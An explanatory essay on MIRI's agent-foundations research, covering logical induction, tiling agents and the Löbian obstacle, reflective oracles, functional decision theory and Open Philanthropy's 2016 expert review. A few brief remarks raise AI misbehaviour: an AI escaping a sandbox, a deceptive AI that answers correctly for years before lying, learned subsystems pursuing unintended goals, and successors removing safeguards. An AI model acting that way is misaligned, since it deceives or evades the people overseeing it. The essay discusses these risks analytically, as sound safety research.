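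The logical induction criterion weakens the older requirement that no bookmaker can be certain to profit from a reasoner's bets. The reasoner may lose to a bookmaker who has already done an enormous calculation, but it cannot keep losing indefinitely to one with limited computing time.

### Pricing the digits of π

Suppose that on each day n the market prices a new claim, "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 5". These claims are short to write, but as n grows, settling them takes an enormous amount of calculation. If the market keeps pricing the new claims at 0.30 and a tenth of them are true, a trader that sells a share receives 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, so it gains an average of 20 cents a share.

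Selling a share every day would not count as exploiting the market, though, because there is no limit to what the seller might lose. The digits take longer and longer to calculate, so unsettled shares pile up. As far as anyone has proved, all of those digits could be 5s, and the seller would lose 70 cents on each share. With 1,000 unsettled shares, its holdings could be worth −$700.

A more careful trader sells one share and waits until the digit is proved before selling another, so it never has more than 70 cents at stake on unsettled claims. Three 5s in a row at the start would still cost it $2.10. But if a tenth of the claims it bets on are true in the long run, its gains overtake its losses, and after 1,000 settled shares it should be about $200 ahead. Because its losses are limited while its profits can keep growing, a market that kept returning to 0.30 would not be a logical inductor.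 The same trader would profit if the price stayed clearly above 0.10, and a buyer would profit if it stayed clearly below, at 0.04 for example. The prices of new claims must therefore approach 0.10. Once a digit is known, the price of the claim about it moves to 0 or 1.

This argument assumes that traders have no efficient way to pick out claims that are true more often than the rest. Nobody has proved this for the digits of π. If traders could predict the digits, they would trade on their predictions, and prices would have to reflect those predictions instead.

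A trader can also limit its losses by spending less each time. Suppose the axioms do not rule a statement out, but its price keeps falling towards zero. A trader with $1 can buy one share once the price is below 50 cents, another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit, and each could be worth $1. The price of such a statement therefore can't fall all the way to zero.

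### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that a computer program could meet their definition. This was difficult because prices depend on trades, which in turn depend on prices. For example, traders might bet on the sentence "the market price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price.

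For this reason the definition allows only traders whose orders change continuously with prices. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, extends this to many prices at once. The algorithm reads the trader's instructions, works out suitable prices, and posts them.

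The algorithm must guard against infinitely many traders, so it combines them into one large firm. Each day it adds more traders to the firm and alters their trades to keep each one within a budget. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm cannot exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market either.

### What follows from the definition

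Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof. If a logical inductor lacked some good property, a trader could make unlimited money from the fault, and the definition rules that out.

| Guarantee | How a trader would profit if it failed |
|---|---|
| Convergence: the price of every statement settles down | Buy every time the price falls below 40 cents and sell every time it rises above 60 |
| Coherence in the limit: the final prices obey the laws of probability | Keep buying a proved statement whose price stays at 95 cents |
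| Timely learning: if a fast program lists only theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 | Buy a theorem priced below 95 cents, wait for its proof, and repeat |
| Logical relationships: if exactly one statement in each listed group is true, the prices in the nth group on day n approach a total of $1 | When a group's prices add up to $1.05, sell one share of each, wait until the group settles, and repeat |

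Logical induction's main attraction is timely learning, since Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Nobody can prove this in general, but each case can be proved by running the program. A logical inductor will eventually assign a probability near 1, by day n, to the nth output being 0, 1 or 2, even though that run may not finish for another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones. Logical induction also implies inductive coherence and gives the 10% answer for π, so one algorithm has the properties that the April papers had obtained separately.

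Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the claims they give a probability of about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this frequency settles. It may not settle if the truth comes in ever-larger clusters, like the coins that the forecasting algorithms handled badly. Even if a reasoner is right to give each claim in the newest cluster a 50% chance, nearly all of its recent claims will turn out the same way. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the observed frequency keeps returning to roughly the assigned probability. If a trader can determine how earlier claims turned out before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one, the average error does go to zero.

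The results about self-trust bear most directly on the original agenda, which asked how an agent could trust a successor without a proof. Roughly, a logical inductor satisfies

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

If a logical inductor learned that it would later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it would consider the statement about 95% likely or more today. It comes to rely on its future beliefs through experience, without needing a proof that it is reliable. Similarly, a logical inductor that works from the axioms of arithmetic comes to expect that a search of any given length will find no contradiction in them, but it never becomes certain that they are consistent.

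Logical induction also handles self-referential sentences. For the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents", the price on day n gets so close to 80 cents as n grows that no trader can predict which side it will fall on.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed their method to satisfy only two: that a computer can run it, and that no efficient trader can exploit it. It turned out to satisfy ten others as well, which is good evidence, even to an outsider, that the definition captures something real. MIRI drew up the list but did not invent most of the requirements. Leonard Savage had asked for something like the 10% rule in 1967, and I. J. Good had asked for approximate coherence in 1950. Logical inductors lack some of the listed properties. One is becoming certain of a general law after seeing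 every example of it, which no computable method can do while also being coherent in the limit.

### Guarantees without dates

The theorems describe what happens eventually, without putting a useful limit on how long it takes. *Logical Induction* proves that if someone replaces all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore give absurd answers for a billion years and still meet the definition, so watching a real system's behavior could neither confirm nor rule out that it meets the definition.

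The algorithm is inefficient, and its designers called it "ultimately impractical". Giving the traders less time would make it faster but less intelligent. It also doesn't choose which questions to spend time on, which is a large part of reasoning with limited time. When MIRI announced the result, it compared the algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which also describes an ideal but not a usable program. Logical induction has the advantage that a computer could in principle run it, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. If it runs forever, its final probabilities also predict ordinary sequences of data at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor.

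*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies another gap. Logical induction sets a standard that a good reasoner must eventually reach, but it puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do. It also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Those questions might matter more to a safety engineer. For example, a theorem about what an AI will eventually learn does not help someone who needs to know whether it could work out how to escape a sandbox within a given time.

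### What came of it

The natural next step was to build an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes why this is hard. In the $5 and $10 puzzle, an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each choice does not always learn to take the $10. If the agent never takes the $10, the market never settles bets about what would have happened if it had, so a wrong belief about that choice can last forever and keep the agent from making it. The other obstacle is that logical inductors offer no way for an agent to act on the plan it would have chosen before it learned the results of certain computations.

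*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that does not assume agents know all the consequences of what they know. The agent considers hypotheses that predict particular rewards for particular choices. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose predictions of reward hold up. This deals with the problem of the untaken $10 fairly directly, since the agent has to test a hypothesis that predicts $10. The paper also proves a "folk theorem", a result about which outcomes repeated play can lead to, for several such agents playing against each other. A theory that assumes perfect logical knowledge can run into contradictions in games, because players have to predict one another.

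Requiring an agent to constantly test hypotheses is reasonable when the worst result is getting $5 instead of $10. It is much less reasonable when the agent has access to dangerous machinery, because testing some hypotheses would mean taking actions that nobody wants it to try even once. This requirement would have to change before anyone used the theory as a design for a safe agent.

Logical induction and this theory of choice do not directly address safety. Their theorems concern what a reasoner comes to believe and which rewards it learns to pursue, and an AI with harmful goals could satisfy them as well as any other AI. MIRI's case for their relevance is indirect. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, one of MIRI's researchers wrote that practical advanced AI will "almost certainly not be logic-based", but he expected any generally intelligent machine to face problems where it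 must manage uncertainty because it cannot deduce everything in time. If so, a theory of that uncertainty would help people understand what such a machine is doing.

The closest connection to safety may be Hardy's position. People who supervise an AI that is better at mathematics than they are will have to decide when to trust claims they cannot check, and timely learning shows that a limited reasoner can come to trust a source that is always right. But a deceptive AI could give correct answers for years and then start to lie. A logical inductor would eventually adjust to that too, but the theorem sets no limit on how many lies it might believe first.

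## What became of the other problems on MIRI's original agenda?

Logical induction dealt with one of the four topics that Soares and Fallenstein listed under highly reliable agent design in 2014. Two of the others, trust in more capable successors and decision theory, have had a more mixed history. Work on agents inside the world also led to the related problem of how an agent can predict other agents as complicated as itself while they are predicting it.

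### Trusting a successor

In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares describe the task as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied the simplest case in 2013. In such a case, an agent might run a factory and act only when it can prove that the action will not cause an explosion. It could hand the factory to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system.

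The agent needs a general argument for trusting this successor. The obvious argument is that the successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe, and whatever the system proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step fails. By Löb's theorem, if the agent's system could prove that any action it proves safe really is safe, it could also prove that every action is safe, including one that blows up the factory. A sound system therefore cannot prove that its own safety proofs are correct, so the agent has no grounds for approving a successor that reasons the same way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. They call agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

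An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose system 10 can prove that system 9 is reliable, system 9 can prove the same of system 8, and so on. After ten handovers, the agent in charge uses system 0 and cannot approve a successor. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested starting with a high enough system to last as many generations as needed. Soares replied that this treats a symptom. Nobody at MIRI planned to run such agents, and the obstacle interested him because it showed that the best available models of reasoning failed when applied to themselves.

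Another way around the problem is to limit what the successor may do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the successor may think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular judgements as they arrive, rather than guarantee all of them in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code. The drawback is that the oldest and least capable part of the system still makes the final decisions.

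Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. If an agent knows that whatever it knows is true, then by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including the false ones. Game theorists and philosophers use these logics to model agents, so the obstacle matters to some people who have no interest in MIRI's agents. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge.

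MIRI's most concrete attempt was a piece of software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, worked with HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They wanted it to accept a statement on the grounds that a copy of the same logic, described inside HOL4, could prove it. As MIRI explained when it announced the paper, Kumar and collaborators had already defined within HOL what it means for HOL to prove something, and what counts as a model of HOL. A model here is a collection of sets that stand in for numbers, functions and so on. The new argument has two steps:

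1. Anything the inner copy can prove is true in every model. Kumar and collaborators had proved this earlier.
2. The software builds one particular model whose contents match the objects outside it, and produces a proof of the match for the statement in question. If the statement is true in the model, it is therefore true outside as well.

Gödel's theorem means that this kind of trust needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one. The outer logic uses this assumption to trust the inner copy, but the inner copy cannot use it again to trust a further copy. For a program that replaces itself repeatedly, they assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

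They implemented all of this, which is unusual for an agent foundations paper. But an outside reviewer noted that they had not used it to verify any self-replacing program, and apparently had no working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed work. He hoped to nudge people who build verification tools towards tools for systems that change, and said that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

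Critics doubted that proofs were the right setting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes came from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought an agent could probably avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities and judging its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this, since people do more or less trust themselves. But he argued that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too, and that a heuristic is unlikely to work well if it approximates a method that fails.

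Researchers have since turned to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that some of these agents do. They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

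In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start. It then has no reason to modify itself if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how its code works. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and so never has to trust a later self.

The other version decides what to do in each situation separately, which can leave it with less than it could have got. Suppose somebody asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it will press red on the other too, and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent is not caught in traps like this one. With four further assumptions,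 they prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Two of the assumptions are very strong. One is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The other is that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

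*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed follow-up, relaxes the assumption about future choices. If an agent undervalues its future choice by at most $2, then modifying itself can look at most $2 better than leaving itself alone. The follow-up also claims that an agent that learns by testing hypotheses can reduce its average error to zero, provided that either its choices meet a further condition on how they are related or the agent keeps exploring. The theory of choice that Oesterheld and colleagues proposed in 2023 also requires constant exploration, which is worrying in a dangerous machine.

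Self-trust is therefore partly solved. An idealised agent can approve a successor in several ways, with known drawbacks. Nobody has shown that a realistic learning system would keep its safeguards when it could remove them, and Demski and colleagues say that their theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this type would show only that an agent keeps its initial properties, which might be bad.

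### Agents that model each other

Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Each starts by assigning probabilities to a list of strategies the other might be using, then updates them as the game goes on. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such players learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition called a "grain of truth". The players also come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

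It is hard to write a list that meets this condition. If Bob's list contains every computable strategy, his best reply to the whole list is not computable. Bob's own strategy is then missing from the list, and if Ann uses the same list, she gives it zero probability. AIXI has this problem when it meets another AIXI. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

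In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed an imaginary device, the reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether some program $T$, given input $x$, will output 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if $T$ itself consults the oracle:

$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Pr(T^O(x)=1)>p\\ 0 & \text{if } \Pr(T^O(x)=0)>1-p\end{cases}$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite. An oracle that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" would be wrong. But if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither condition holds and the random answer is allowed. Every reflective oracle must toss a fair coin here, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form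 (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out. A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices in much the same way, by settling very close to the point where neither answer is clearly right.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. A program with such an oracle can also work out the best reply to beliefs about this class, so the best replies belong to the class too, which is enough for the grain of truth. Having the grain of truth does not guarantee good play in an unknown world, because a Bayesian agent may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief. But the three researchers also showed that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability,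 and act for a while as if it were true.

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is final. They also showed that programs cannot use reflective oracles to decide whether any given program will ever stop, because the random answers remove too much information.

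The 2016 proof of this covered oracles for programs that output single bits. In 2025 Cole Wyeth and his co-authors extended it to larger sets of symbols, which most games need. With three possible moves, the oracle's answers about each move have to fit together into one set of probabilities, so Wyeth and his co-authors tightened the oracle's definition and proved that a limit-computable oracle still exists. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, covers both games whose rules the players know and those whose rules they have to learn.

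This problem is solved in the form that game theorists posed it, and anyone can check the proof. However, the solution requires all the players to consult the same oracle. Different oracles can lead them to different equilibria, so sharing one helps coordinate them. The oracle also lets an agent look up what another agent will do. The solution is therefore little help with the problem of trusting successors, since trusting an agent is easy if you can predict everything it will do.

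Löb's theorem, which makes self-trust difficult, can help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so P will be true. The programs' proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both programs cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because neither cooperates without a proof. In 2016 Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited time to search. Soares cited it, along with the grain of truth result, as an answer that came from applying strange tools to game theory.

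### Functional decision theory

MIRI's work on decision theory attracted more attention from philosophers. Most of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone.

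According to causal decision theory, you should take both boxes. The predictor has already made her move, so whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gets you $1,000 more. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats your choice as the output of a function that the predictor also worked out, at least approximately, when she made her prediction. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results everywhere the function is calculated:

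$$\text{one box: } 0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99\times\$1{,}000+0.01\times\$1{,}001{,}000=\$11{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news, gives the same answer here. The two theories give different answers in medical cases. Suppose a gene causes both a fatal disease and a fondness for chewing gum, but gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum is bad news because it suggests the agent has the gene, so an evidential agent might refuse it. A functional agent chews it, because its decision function doesn't affect the gene. Soares described the aim as a simple, principled rule that makes more money than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and more than evidential decision theory in the medical cases.

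The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that functional decision theory gives bad advice to people who are already in trouble. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's secret, and exposure would hurt him much more than paying. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because blackmailers don't target people they expect to refuse. But this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. Schwarz granted that people can benefit from being the kind of person who refuses, but he denied that this makes refusing the right choice.

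William MacAskill gave a harsher example in 2019. You must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will kill you if you choose that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The boxes were set up by a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and her rule was to put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though you can see the bomb.

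Defenders reply that people who take the left box will almost never find a bomb there. Before the predictor acts, a policy of taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, and a policy of taking the right box costs $100. Most people would accept that risk to save $100, since they accept far greater ones when they drive across town for a bargain. Demski and colleagues describe a milder case with the same structure. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $10. On tails, he gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $10.

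The two sides mostly agree about the calculations but disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should judge a policy in advance or an action at the moment of choosing. The policy seems more relevant to someone designing a machine, because the designer chooses in advance. That is a good reason to build a machine that follows such policies, but it does not show that a person looking at a bomb ought to take it.

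MacAskill's other main objection is harder to answer. The theory depends on whether the predictor is calculating the same function as you, and he argued that there is often no fact of the matter. Suppose two calculators show the same digits, but their makers use opposite signs for negative numbers. Whether the calculators compute the same function depends on how we read the display. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged a closely related gap in the theory, since they had no general account of what would follow if a function gave an output other than its actual one. The same question appears in the 2014 agenda, where it concerns deterministic programs, and it also underlies the $5 and $10 puzzle. Functional decision theory therefore restates the problem without solving it, though it gives clear answers when everyone agrees about what the predictor is calculating.

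The academic reception of functional decision theory has been mixed. Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the journal rejected it because it had already been through one round. A related paper by Ben Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of philosophy's most selective journals. Philosophers had discussed similar ideas before MIRI did. David Gauthier, for example, argued in 1986 that it can be rational to act on a disposition that benefits you even when the particular act does not.

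Dewey, the programme officer who studied the agenda for Open Philanthropy, was "pretty sure" in 2017 that this work was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the absence of good objections. He also noticed that few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. Schwarz and MacAskill have since published objections, so his second reason is now weaker. Poor communication also doesn't explain why Schwarz, a specialist who read the paper closely, thought it was wrong.

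### A new list of questions

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant reorganised the agenda in *Embedded Agency*, which they first published as a series of illustrated posts. The 2014 agenda had presented its topics largely as separate gaps in theory, whereas *Embedded Agency* traced them to ways an agent inside the world differs from AIXI.

| Feature of the agent | Heading in 2018 | Where the older problems went |
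|---|---|---|
| It has no clear boundary with the world | Decision theory | Copies, predictors, the $5 and $10 puzzle |
| It is smaller than the world | Embedded world-models | Induction inside the world, logical uncertainty, the grain of truth |
| It can change itself or build other agents | Robust delegation | Trust in successors, corrigibility, specifying values |
| It is made of parts | Subsystem alignment | Little in the 2014 agenda |

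Garrabrant later said that he had started from MIRI's existing work and tried to explain why anyone would be interested in it. By his account, he was describing a pattern that was already there, so the sequence should get little credit for the individual problems. It counts as progress only if the new arrangement is itself a result.

That claim is plausible if the arrangement changes what researchers try to prove. The old question about successors concerned proof systems, while robust delegation asks more generally when an agent can trust another that it cannot fully predict. Demski and colleagues apply this to an AI and its later versions, to agents in general, to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI that lets people correct it. A theorem covering all of these would connect self-trust to corrigibility, which the 2014 agenda treated as a separate problem, but nobody has one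 so far. Open Philanthropy's adviser had already argued in 2016 that probabilistic agents might avoid the Löbian obstacle, so researchers did not need the new list to start looking beyond proofs.

Subsystem alignment is better evidence, because researchers developed the problem further. If an agent searches for good plans by running smaller searches inside itself, those searches may pursue goals of their own. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others developed a version of this worry for machine learning, in which a trained model pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. Researchers who had never worked on agent foundations took up the question. However, people in the same small circle developed both versions at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much the list contributed.

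A list of questions is also much harder to refute than a theorem. If nobody answers the questions, supporters and critics can still disagree about whether they are deep or badly chosen. The grain of truth result, the strongest answer to any of the problems discussed here, came two years before the sequence. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over a decade, so there may be few later answers partly because few people were working on the problems.

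## What happened when a funder had the work reviewed by experts?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy asked experts how good the research was and whether it would make AI safer. It also asked MIRI to predict what the experts would say, and MIRI answered before the reviews came in. Few grant reviews include such a prediction, and having one makes this review easier to learn from.

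### The design

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for the proof checker HOL. Two were the April 2016 papers on logical uncertainty, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The fourth was *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on the same topic, and the fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher was likely to contribute.

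Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The reviewers considered whether the results were new and correct, how hard they would be for others to derive, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers concentrated on how much the work would contribute to AI safety. Dewey spent his 100 hours on the same question. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

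The eight academics never assessed logical induction, the result that supporters now cite most often. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews of the presentation.

The design also had no comparison group. If the same people had read four papers from a respected university group working on equally abstract questions, we could tell how much of their reaction was to MIRI and how much was to this kind of theory.

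### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summarized both groups' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After discussing it with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

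The HOL paper was the exception. According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The project required both advanced mathematical logic and software development skills, and few people have both. The reviewer called the results an important milestone, although somebody with the right background could probably have finished the programming in well under a year. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

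Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* were less enthusiastic. One accepted that the theorems seemed correct but did not see why the properties they established were the right ones to want. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time (the exponent itself grows exponentially), and anyone who has to stop it early cannot tell how close its current probability is to the final one. The second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about the running time because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable, so he considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress.

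*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could do the work in a day or two. The first reviewer also thought it strange, and possibly self-defeating, to use unlimited computing power on a question that arises only because computing power is limited.

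The same reviewer found gaps in the proof. EvOp, the paper's forecasting algorithm, compares two advisers in a series of rounds, and the proof works only if each round is fair given what has happened so far. But the quantities describing each round seemed to depend on how many rounds there would be, which depends on later results. Suppose a gambler plays until he runs out of money. If you know he will play another round, you know he won't lose everything in this one, so the ordinary odds no longer apply to this round.

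Another gap concerned a limit on the probability that a total reaches a threshold. Such a limit holds only if the threshold is chosen in advance. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 60 heads less than 3% of the time. But if you count the heads first and then set the threshold to that number, the total always reaches it.

The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and suggested a fix for the threshold. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the three researchers behind the paper, posted clarifications confirming that the quantities in question depend only on what the forecaster has already observed, and MIRI added them to the paper. The review's clearest achievement was that an expert who did not share MIRI's outlook found specific faults, and MIRI improved the proof in response.

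One outside reviewer also made a mistake that Soares could point to. The reviewer asked why the paper had not tried the simplest standard method, which gives each adviser a weight that shrinks exponentially as its errors add up. The paper's example of the repeated coin predictions was meant to show that this method fails. The other outside reviewer had read the example but did not think it justified abandoning the usual measure of error.

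### Difficulty and relevance

MIRI and the reviewers largely agreed on how difficult the theorems were. Soares said that neither of the two April papers was particularly compelling on its own, and he agreed with "pretty much all" of the harshest review of *Asymptotic Convergence*. He later added that the proof had taken less than a week to finish. MIRI was interested instead in the conflict between the two methods.

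One of the advisers had noticed this. In a discouraging review of *Inductive Coherence*, the adviser wrote that the difficulty of reconciling the two methods was perhaps more interesting than the paper, and could imagine it "panning out". It did within months, when MIRI released logical induction. The adviser had also listed their own misjudgment of the result among the most likely ways it might turn out to matter. Neither remark was apparent from the overall rating.

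The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed society within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

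The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* distinguished between a system that reasons perfectly and one that is safe. A system can miss a pattern in mathematics and still be safe if it knows how unsure it is, whereas one that meets MIRI's requirement can be certain of something it hasn't proved, provided it would eventually correct the error. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning. Researchers had found that ordinary Q-learning systematically overestimates how well things will go. Double Q-learning reduces this bias and improved the performance of real systems.

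Soares thought this was good research too, but that the machine-learning community would do it without MIRI. He thought most of the difference in priorities came from two other disagreements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a very capable AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first. An expert could not settle either question by reading the five submissions.

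The reviewers did more than check how hard the theorems were. One asked why anyone should want inductive coherence, and another said that EvOp's model of prediction left out information a real forecaster would have. Some defenders of MIRI complained that a test of technical difficulty would miss its real strength, which was building theories, but both of these reviewers were challenging the theory itself.

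### What Soares expected

Before the reviews, Soares gave the probability that outside reviewers would find each written work bad, "meh" or good. The last column roughly summarizes what the reviewers concluded.

| Work | Bad | Meh | Good | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Correct but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proof, little added |
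| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

By these numbers, Soares expected 0.63 "good" verdicts out of four, if each paper had received a single verdict. One paper clearly did well, so his overall expectation was about right, but it was the HOL paper, which he had given only a 10% chance. He had expected most reviewers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to get around Gödel's theorem.

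Some of his more specific predictions were more accurate. He expected people to say that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications from its field, and an outside reviewer and an adviser both said so. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. Nobody claimed to have refuted it, but one reviewer said that the proof did not establish it, so this prediction was at best half right.

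Soares also expected the advisers to rate the work higher for progress on MIRI's own terms than for importance to safety. For the HOL paper, he gave a 50% chance of a "good" rating on progress but only a 15% chance of one on importance. The reviews matched this expectation, as one adviser called the paper a meaningful step forward and the other said it advanced a natural approach to the problem, but both doubted that practical AI systems would ever face that problem. The first adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the second rated it less promising than usual.

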